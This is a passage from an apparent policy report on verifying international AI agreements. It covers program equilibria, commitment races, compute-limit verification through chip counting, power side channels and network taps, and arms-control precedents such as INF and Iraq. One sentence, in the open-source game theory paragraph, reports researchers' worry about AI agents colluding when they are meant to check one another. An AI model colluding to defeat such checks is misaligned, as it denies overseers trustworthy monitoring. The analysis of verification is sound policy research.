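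U₁(P₁, P₂) ≥ U₁(P′, P₂) for every program P′ that player 1 could submit,

and likewise for player 2. P₁ and P₂ are the two programs, and U₁ is player 1's payoff.

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
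| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets each player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

Now suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. If A switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and B's program defects. A then gets 1 at most, so A has no reason to switch, and neither does B. They can therefore cooperate even if they play only once and can't punish a cheat later. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so being able to read the other program makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it.

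Tennenholtz proves more generally that programs can support any set of payoffs the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if all the others tried to minimize that player's payoff.

Exact copying is fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two slightly different versions of the program will defect against each other. Rival governments are unlikely to adopt identical text.

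A program can look at the other program's behaviour instead. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the opponent would act against it and does the same. If two such programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but the 5% chance ends the chain after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that choice, so both players end up cooperating. A player who always defected against this program would get 5 one time in 20 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating.

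Another approach, studied in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), is a program that defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Nobody can exploit this program, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will too. Two copies of it cooperate, rather than getting stuck waiting for each other, if the permitted length is great enough. A short proof that they will cooperate would cause them to do so, and a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, guarantees that a self-fulfilling statement of this kind has a proof. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs that simulate their opponents also cooperate with programs that look for proofs, so two rivals would not have to agree on a method.

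It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Simulation can handle an opaque program, but with more than two players, each simulation may start two more and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers. They also prove that without one, simulation cannot support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

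### Which program is in control?

The main practical objection is that reading a program does not show that it is the one being run. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by having a shared computer run the players' programs. Critch and colleagues assume that each institution can fully see the other's true operating procedures. Rival governments have no such computer, and either could publish a cooperative program while running another.

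Even the right program might not control what happens. Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs need not have the authority to carry out their choices, so a military command could ignore what the program chose. A rival that has read a flawless program still attacks if it sees a 25% chance that an aggressive government is not using that program.

FlexHEGs might help by certifying what a particular chip had run, but they could not certify anything about other chips or the people giving orders. Leskelä adds that a party could secretly change something important in its surroundings before allowing itself to be inspected.

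Reading a program correctly is also difficult. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code. In another experiment, a language model wrote the programs, using the same payoffs as in the table above. When the researchers told it to deceive where useful, some of its programs contained feints, but those programs did not earn substantially more than their opponents. Newer models should be better both at reading code and at hiding intentions in it.

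Partial knowledge can still support cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's full text. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation to last. They treat this as a warning because they worry about AI agents colluding when they are supposed to check one another. The result is more encouraging for governments trying to avoid a war, but it does not answer the main objection, which is that a player could show one program and run another. The model rules this out by making each belief depend on the program the opponent actually submits.

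### The rush to commit first

If binding oneself brings an advantage, each party has a reason to do it first. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" before the seller commits gets the house at that price, while a seller who first says "$19,000, cross my heart" gets $19,000. If they bargain by letter, both may sign before either letter arrives. They are then bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale, although both would have gained from one. A party can even benefit from being known to be unreachable, since no message can then deter it from committing.

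A commitment race over AI could end in a clash that neither side wanted. One government might build a system that automatically sabotages any training run above a certain size, while its rival starts a larger run that nobody can stop. If each acted before it learned what the other had done, neither could back out. Schelling notes that fear of such an outcome may discourage parties from committing, but only if they recognise the danger in time.

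Promises of restraint are less dangerous in this respect, because two promises not to attack do not conflict. Leskelä thinks cooperative commitments may also be easier to make credible than threats. Both sides have to work to check a complicated commitment, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because they work well for destructive threats but may be unable to encode a complex agreement. The sensors and locks that governments developed to guarantee restraint might therefore be easier to use for guaranteeing retaliation.

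Schelling suggests that parties who do not trust each other should divide a large promise into small steps. If two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross on condition that the other does too, whoever pays first may be cheated. If they take turns making small payments, neither risks more than one payment. Governments could likewise move chips abroad or fit constraints to weapons one batch at a time, and each could stop if the other did. This protects them only if no single step is large enough to give one side a decisive advantage.

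## Checking that a promise about AI is being kept

Dividing a promise into small steps protects each side only if that side can tell whether the other has taken its latest step. This requires verification, the methods one party uses to gain confidence that another is keeping agreed rules.

Suppose a state promises that for one year nobody on its territory will carry out a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications). Proposals for AI treaties often contain such limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set size, with limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations.

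Suppose too that all training uses 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in that format, so a company with 300,000 of these chips could reach the limit in about 39 days. With 8-bit numbers the chips are about twice as fast, which would halve the time. Real training runs are slower than the chips' top speed, but an inspector who assumes top speed for the format in use will not underestimate what the chips can do. Inspections also have to be frequent, because a rival that learned of the breach after two months could no longer stop the run.

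The state has to show that its known computers obeyed the limit and that it has no hidden computers that broke it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into four checks. At known sites, inspectors check that the operator did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the limit, and that the computers did nothing else. The fourth check is for undeclared computers. A state that cheats has to defeat only one check and will choose the weakest, so better inspection of known sites achieves little if hidden sites are easy to run.

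### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the state is cheating, and expects the state to dominate it if the cheating succeeds. In the running example, the rival attacks when it puts the chance of cheating above 20%, so it attacks if there is no inspection. Inspectors would raise an alarm 80% of the time when the state is cheating and 5% of the time when it is honest. Out of 1,000 cases, the state cheats in 300, and the inspectors catch 240 and miss 60. In the 700 honest cases, they raise 35 false alarms and report 665 clean results. A clean result therefore lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of cheating to about 8% (60 of 725 cases), and an alarm raises it to about 87% (240 of 275).

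The general formula is Bayes' rule:

suspicion after a clean result = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

where q is the suspicion beforehand, d the chance of detecting a cheat and f the chance of a false alarm. With q at 30% and f at 5%, the result depends on d as follows:

| Chance of detecting a cheat | Suspicion after a clean result | Suspicion after an alarm | Rival's response to a clean result |
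|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 87% | Waits |
| 50% | 18% | 81% | Waits |
| 30% | 24% | 72% | Attacks |
| 5% | 30% | 30% | Attacks |

Inspectors must be able to catch about 45% of cheats before a clean result is enough to hold the rival back. If they catch 95% at known sites but only 30% at hidden ones, a state that knows this will cheat at a hidden site, so the 30% rate applies.

False alarms are dangerous too. An alarm would raise even a fairly trusting rival's suspicion from 5% to 46%. An honest state inspected every month would have close to an even chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The two sides therefore need some response to an alarm other than war. Baker and colleagues suggest requests for clarification, then a focused investigation, then a temporary pause of the suspect computers. Repeating the inspection would also help, but slowly. Three clean results in a row would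 lower a rival's suspicion from 87% to 59%, then 23%, then 6%, and only if whatever caused the first alarm did not affect the later inspections.

### Declaring the chips and counting them

The state first declares where its large computing clusters are, who owns them and what they have been used for. Baker and colleagues would require this information only from organisations with thousands of AI chips.

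Inspectors then have to confirm the declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to do so. Inspectors could visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. This could start immediately, but the state would have to let foreign inspectors in. Alternatively, servers around the world could send messages to each chip and time its replies, since the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so the method probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

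Inspectors can check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If a share m of the declared chips is missing, a random sample of k chips has a 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ chance of including at least one missing chip. With 1% missing, a sample of 300 would do so 95% of the time, whether the site had declared 30,000 or 300,000 chips.

### Checking what the chips did

At top speed, 300,000 chips could do about 9.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. The state would break its promise if it diverted about 11% of that capacity to a single run, so inspectors must account for the other 89%. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check whether it is correct, and the operator then shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a violation.

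To test the register, inspectors can rerun random pieces of the declared work and compare the results. They need a computing cluster that both governments trust with the operator's models and data, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to achieve. Rerunning shows only that the declared work is genuine, and the operator may have done other work that it didn't declare.

A power meter could help with that, because every operation uses energy and the operator cannot alter a meter that the inspectors control. The difficulty is that operations differ in how much energy they use, so the same reading is compatible with different amounts of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much an operator could hide. As a share of the machine's capacity, hidden work cannot exceed the smaller of

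h × (r₁ − r₀)/r₂ + s and g × (1 − h)

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The first expression is the energy limit: r₁ and r₀ are the most and the least energy that a declared operation might use, r₂ is the least that a hidden one might use, and s allows for uncertainty about the power a chip draws when idle. The second expression is the time limit, because hidden work must fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The factor g is how many times faster the hidden operations could run.

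On Nvidia's older A100 chips, the energy figures were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, s was about 0.26 and g was 2. The worst case occurs when declared work uses 42% of capacity and both expressions equal about 1.16. A meter alone therefore cannot rule out hidden work amounting to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. This is an upper limit, but in a test the researchers hid work worth 41% of capacity. If inspectors also rerun the declared work and measure its energy use, the limit falls to 34%. With further assumptions about the type of hidden work and the chips' idle state, it falls to 5.9%.

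If those shares held for the 300,000 chips, only the last would be below the 11% that breaks the promise. It is also the least reliable, because it depends on the inspectors' chips using almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2–3% between chips of the same model, and did not measure other models or cooling systems.

The way a chip's current varies over time may reveal more than the total it draws. Training repeatedly updates the model, and each update leaves a recognisable trace in the current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their software distinguished training from ordinary use of a model and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised the training in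 four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It recognised three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the hardest only 48–88% of the time. A second test aimed at the updates themselves raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

The chip's own sensors are easier to use than a probe. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached similar accuracy with these sensors across nine types of chip. But the operator controls the software that the readings pass through, and could use it to falsify them.

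An inspector cannot know in advance every way to disguise forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore taught a detector only what permitted work looks like and had it flag everything else. The detector caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden within permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

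These results are impressive, but they come from one chip running a small model. At the same false-alarm rate, 300,000 chips would produce about 34,000 false alarms an hour. A real breach would keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for persistent ones. Nobody has yet shown that this works at a large site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies a whole data centre, but with simulated power readings.

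Kimpson also found that the detector's reliability depends on its recording of permitted work. If inspectors leave out some permitted activity, the detector usually raises constant alarms, so the inspectors can tell that something is wrong. If the recording includes undeclared training, the detector can fail to raise an alarm when training happens later. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with training they run themselves. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something the operator had not declared, which might be a harmless mistake.

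Inspectors could also monitor the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records a short digital fingerprint of all this traffic. The operator keeps the data, and inspectors later ask to check random pieces against the fingerprints. By the sampling formula above, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting that the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, but only a 27% chance if it had misreported 0.01%. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network, but it would not prevent the training itself, and guards would still be needed to stop anyone from carrying the model out of the building.

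Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler restriction. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to be on site but would not need access to the operator's code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, which weakens the restriction.

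### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers. In principle, each could support all four checks by itself, so if one failed, the others could still support them.

| Layer | What it can detect | What it needs | Readiness | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which models, data and code a chip ran | Chips that accept only approved system software and sign records of their work | Some chips have basic versions, probably too weak against a state | The owner cannot break the features |
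| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Devices that both sides have examined, and access to unencrypted data | Designs and first pilots | The taps cover every connection that matters |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | More computing than declared, or a different kind | Sensors on chips or racks, and a trusted cluster for reruns | Experiments on single chips | Inspectors can predict the readings that honest work would give |
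| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Safe, regular contact between staff and inspectors | Could start soon | Somebody who knows will come forward |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Access to staff and agreed limits on questions | Could start soon | Staff cannot lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Any breach, including a hidden site | Spies, intercepted messages or cyber operations, but no cooperation | Already in use | The agencies can get in, and others will believe what they report |

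The hardware-enabled guarantees of the previous section most closely resemble the network taps. To find hidden clusters, the technical layers would rely mainly on tracking each chip from the factory onward, or on chips and servers that block forbidden work wherever they are.

Using several layers of verification helps more if they fail independently. Suppose three layers would each catch 40% of breaches. If they are independent, together they catch 78%, and a clean result lowers the rival's suspicion of a breach from 30% to about 9%. If all three miss the same breaches, together they catch only 40%, and a clean result lowers suspicion to 21%, just above the threshold. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could easily fail together, because a small and loyal team would defeat both.

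The chance that someone reports a breach therefore depends heavily on how many people know about it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A state that meant to cheat would choose the smaller team, and small teams will become more practical as AI does more of the research.

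Security features in the chips would give the most exact evidence, since with the other layers verifiers have to infer from outside what a chip did. But manufacturers design these chips for speed and rush them to market, and researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading manufacturers. Replacing four million H100s that turned out to be insecure would cost about $120 billion. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks existing features are good enough to begin checking commercial models, but would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

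Scher and Thiergart cover many of the same mechanisms but give more weight to physical access. They expect most of the technical methods to need years of research, but think states could probably verify many agreements at short notice because inspectors inside a data centre can often substitute for the missing technology. This argument is reasonable for counting chips or limiting connections, but less convincing for checking the contents of a secret military project, where the government would have the most reason to keep inspectors out.

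Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume difficult conditions in which developers can train large models across many small data centres, better algorithms quickly reduce the computing needed, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties cover even that work. Under these conditions, states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, which would include the 10²⁷ limit, but five years of serious effort could make this possible. Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

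Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two verification pilots. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a system on a rack of H200 chips that combines network taps with reruns of declared work. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. This is the more informative kind of test, because the researchers who ran the experiments on power readings chose the disguises themselves. The experiments by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp also used the same model of chip, on equipment that Amodo provided.

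### Looking for hidden sites

Measurements at known data centres cannot show that there are no others. A hidden site would need about 32,000 H100s running at top speed to break the 10²⁷ limit within the year. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites with 10,000 or more of these chips, which draw about 10 megawatts or more and need large, distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The estimate rests largely on one open-source analysis, in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

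On these figures, satellites should find a site large enough to break the promise if nobody is trying to hide it. If a government is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The government could also spread a run over several smaller sites. Human sources and whistleblowers might still reveal the run, because people have to build the sites and supply them with power.

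Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips rather than search for buildings. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines and memory needed to produce them, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to track. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A government that secretly held a million H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in 12 days.

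Hidden sites will also get harder to find. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a limit meant to prevent dangerous abilities has to fall. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 chips could exceed it in 12 days, and 1,000 chips in about four months. A hidden site could then be too small for satellites to recognise. Baker and colleagues conclude that no limit of this kind can hold indefinitely, and that its purpose is to gain time to prepare defences.

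### South Africa's uranium

South Africa similarly had to prove to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had not kept back any highly enriched uranium, the material it had used in its nuclear weapons. It had built six weapons and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. It dismantled the weapons, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and admitted only in March 1993 that they had existed.

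They could not search the whole country, so they examined how much the state could have produced. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small product rich in uranium-235 and a large remainder that contains less of it. All the uranium-235 that goes in must end up in one or the other. Natural uranium is about 0.711% uranium-235. If a plant takes in a tonne of it, and the product is 90% uranium-235 and the remainder 0.3%, the plant must have made about 4.6 kilograms of product. If the remainder is really 0.25%, it made about 5.1 kilograms. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the figure for the remainder could therefore hide about half a kilogram of product for every tonne of natural uranium.

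The inspectors compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the declared stocks, visited sites and questioned people who had worked on the programme. South Africa also let them visit places it had not declared. The inspectors concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced, and found no sign that the state had kept anything back. This fell short of proof, and the state had already destroyed many of the weapons documents. But the physical accounts, the records and the staff all supported the same conclusion, and the government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

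Chips resemble uranium in some ways: they come from a few factories, inspectors can count them, and compute accounting tracks chip time much as the uranium balance tracked material at South Africa's enrichment plant. But enrichment leaves tonnes of material that inspectors can measure years later, whereas a chip used in a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards as an unused one. Unless someone recorded the chip's work at the time, inspectors may have nothing to examine. The computing needed for a dangerous model also keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little.

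The comparison with nuclear material fails for a finished model. Secretly removing ten kilograms of uranium from a store leaves a shortfall, but a state that copies a model still has the original, and the copy fits on a few disks. With enough access, inspectors might establish that a government is not training a large model now, but they have no comparable way to confirm that it has deleted every copy of one it trained earlier.

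## Inspection without giving away secrets

Inspectors who can tell whether a government is cheating may also learn how to attack it or copy its work. In the running example, suppose inspectors learn where a state keeps its computers and how it guards them, so that its rival expects to lose 5 by attacking instead of 20. The level of suspicion at which the rival would attack then falls from 20% to 5%. An inspection that catches 80% of cheats still leaves a suspicion of 8% after a clean result, so the rival would attack a state that had just passed.

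Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to limiting weapons is the danger that inspectors will learn other secrets. A state could prove it isn't cheating by opening its territory widely enough, but this danger deters it. Fear of secret cheating therefore cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare.

### How much access a deal needs and how much it can bear

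In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to stop it. The second state can attack, build up its own forces, or offer concessions in return for restraint. The first state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to arm. Both would gain from a deal, but each may be tempted to break it.

The inspected state must expect to lose by cheating. If later payoffs count as much as present ones, this requires

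[a + d(1 − a)] × R ≥ a × G − k

where a is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, d the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded, G the gain from success and k the cost of trying. R is what the two sides save by having a deal, and so the most that the other state can offer as a reward. The cheat forfeits the reward if its new weapons appear or if monitors catch it first. With a at 20%, R at 25, G at 100 and k at 3, the right side is 17, and d must be at least 0.6. Suppose access runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and access of 0.6 gives monitors a 60% chance of detection.

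Inspection can also tempt the inspecting state to attack, because its inspectors learn where to strike. Suppose the best deal it can get is worth 50 to it, while an attack would be worth 36 with no access and 3.5 more for each 0.1 of access. Above 0.4, it does better to attack than to keep the deal. The inspected state can foresee this, so it tolerates at most 0.4. Since deterring cheating requires access of 0.6, no deal is possible.

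Now suppose a tool hides most of what the inspectors do not need to know, so that each 0.1 of access adds only 2 to the value of an attack. The tolerable level rises to 0.7, and any access between 0.6 and 0.7 allows a deal.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would see a breach at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so signing would not weaken it. This result requires perfect monitoring, which is not available for a promise to delete a trained AI model.

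Any agreement with monitoring involves a trade-off between verification and secrecy, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes, but its severity varies. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors could check the first at a few large plants, but might have to search many military bases to check the second. AI falls somewhere between the two. A large training cluster is easy to spot, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking a limit on training could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computers and where the bottlenecks are.

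### The historical evidence

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what spies could see. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and conscription could rapidly enlarge an army, so limits on either would have required inspection. Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that such inspection could work.

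Britain refused to accept inspection at home because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had reason to hide the shortage from France as well as from possible enemies, because France relied on a British guarantee against German attack and would have had reason to doubt it.

Cold War talks on freezing missile forces failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to the arrival of spy satellites, which let each superpower check the other without entering its territory.

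The arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That share shows the cases were important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Politics may explain some of the spending. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. By the same reasoning, the 0.6 in the worked case is partly a political choice, and opponents of a deal can keep raising it.

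Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics causes so much trouble only because inspection is dangerous. If inspection were safe, governments could accept whatever level of it their most suspicious critics demanded. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides must be open to a bargain before its enforcement matters. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, it argues that uncertainty from changes of leadership or social unrest can make agreements possible.

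### Missiles at the factory gate

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Many of these were on mobile launchers and could evade satellites, so the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty needed inspectors. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology and industrial processes to Soviet spies.

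The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* gives the rules. The Americans at Votkinsk, in the Urals, could watch the gates day and night for up to 13 years and patrol the fence, but could not enter the plant. Votkinsk still assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. But the second stage was 3.07 metres long in the SS-25 and 2.87 metres in the SS-20. Inspectors could use an X-ray machine called CargoScan to tell the missiles apart by their dimensions, without seeing how the permitted one worked.

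The inspectors could also open eight missile canisters a year. If 80 canisters left the plant in a year and one held a banned missile, inspectors who opened eight at random would have only a 10% chance of finding it, which is why the X-ray mattered.

The two governments still disagreed about how much the machine should reveal. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent three missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans scan them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that Moscow wanted the machine to photograph only what it needed to establish a missile's dimensions. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about the effect of X-rays on solid fuel. Experts from both sides spent five days at the plant and changed the procedures.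 Scanning began before the end of the month.

Under the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, the inspected side could also examine the inspectors' equipment and exclude anything that could do more than the treaty required. The inspectors had to bring three radiation detectors. The inspected side chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it, and could partly dismantle the other two in the inspectors' presence. If one of the three had contained a hidden recorder, the inspected side would have had a one-in-three chance of choosing it for close study.

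Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect because the radiation they give off can reveal their design. An information barrier is a sealed instrument that measures the object, compares the reading with agreed criteria and displays only the result. It might show a green light if a container holds weapons-grade plutonium and a red light if it does not. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such instruments from 1996, and Britain and Norway later built and tested a joint prototype.

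With an information barrier, the host has to trust the measuring box instead of the inspector, and the inspector has to trust it too. The host fears that the box stores more than it displays, and the inspector fears that it will show green whatever it measures. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the host may never let the inspector open it again. One remedy is to build several identical boxes, pick one at random for the measurement and let the inspector take another apart.

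### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed that it had no such weapons. Coe and Vaynman rely on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found much evidence that Saddam Hussein feared for his life and no evidence for the common assumption that he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons.

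The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. The places inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for him to show. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime.

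Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a state is cheating, and expects a cheating state to obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. If the observer expects an honest state to obstruct them 10% of the time, obstruction raises the estimate to 79%. If the observer understands that an honest but frightened regime would obstruct them 80% of the time, the estimate rises only to 33%. The rival in the running example would still attack at 33%, so a better understanding of Saddam's fears could not have replaced inspection.

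Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have admitted the inspectors and there would have been no war. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because a government that wanted Saddam gone for other reasons might have attacked a disarmed Iraq anyway. American support for coups gave him reason to expect such an attack.

A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state had complied would, in principle, remove the trade-off between verification and secrecy. But the inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and the United States reportedly used them to gather intelligence. This is part of the appeal of giving the inspector's job to a machine.

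### Chips that report on themselves

Confidential computing is a set of security features that seal off data, even from the computer's operator, while a chip works on it. The chip can also attest to its work by using a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of what software it ran.

Suppose a state has promised to keep every training run below 10²⁷ operations. The state and its rival first agree on a short program that adds up the operations in a chip's records. The chip starts only with approved system software, runs the program on the sealed records, and signs the result together with a digital fingerprint of the program. The rival checks the signature and learns that the total was below the limit, without seeing the training data or the model's weights.

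Enough short answers can together reveal a lot. If the rival could choose a new limit for each question, ten yes-or-no answers would place the size of a run in one of 1,024 ranges. The treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially if the rival combined them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

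Better monitoring can therefore make a deal harder to reach. For example, new analytical software might reduce the access needed to deter cheating from 0.6 to 0.5. If it also reveals more secrets at any given level of access, the inspected side might lower the most access it will allow from 0.7 to 0.45, which would be too little to deter cheating. Daley proposes filterability as a standard. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed.

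Manufacturers could build confidential computing into AI chips, but Harack and colleagues outline a scheme that adds separate equipment. Each data centre would contain hardware made only for verification. Both governments would also check a shared data centre, perhaps on neutral ground, that could run computations without exposing either side's data. Hardware with a narrow purpose can be simpler than an AI chip, and so easier to examine. But the shared data centre would be a tempting target, because a flaw there could expose both governments' secrets.

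### Trusting the chip and its maker

A valid signature proves only that someone with the right key signed the statement. A manufacturer that kept copies of the keys could forge reports to the rival, and a hidden flaw in the chip could leak the inspected state's data. If Nvidia's chips checked an American promise, China would have to trust a company that Washington can regulate and pressure. China would have to trust the same company with its secrets if the chips checked a Chinese promise. The chip's owner is also a risk because it has years to tamper with the hardware.

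The rival can tolerate some of this doubt. Suppose it initially sees a 30% chance of cheating, and uncorrupted chips would expose any breach. After a clean report, it still attacks if it thinks a cheating state would have had more than about a 58% chance of corrupting the chips.

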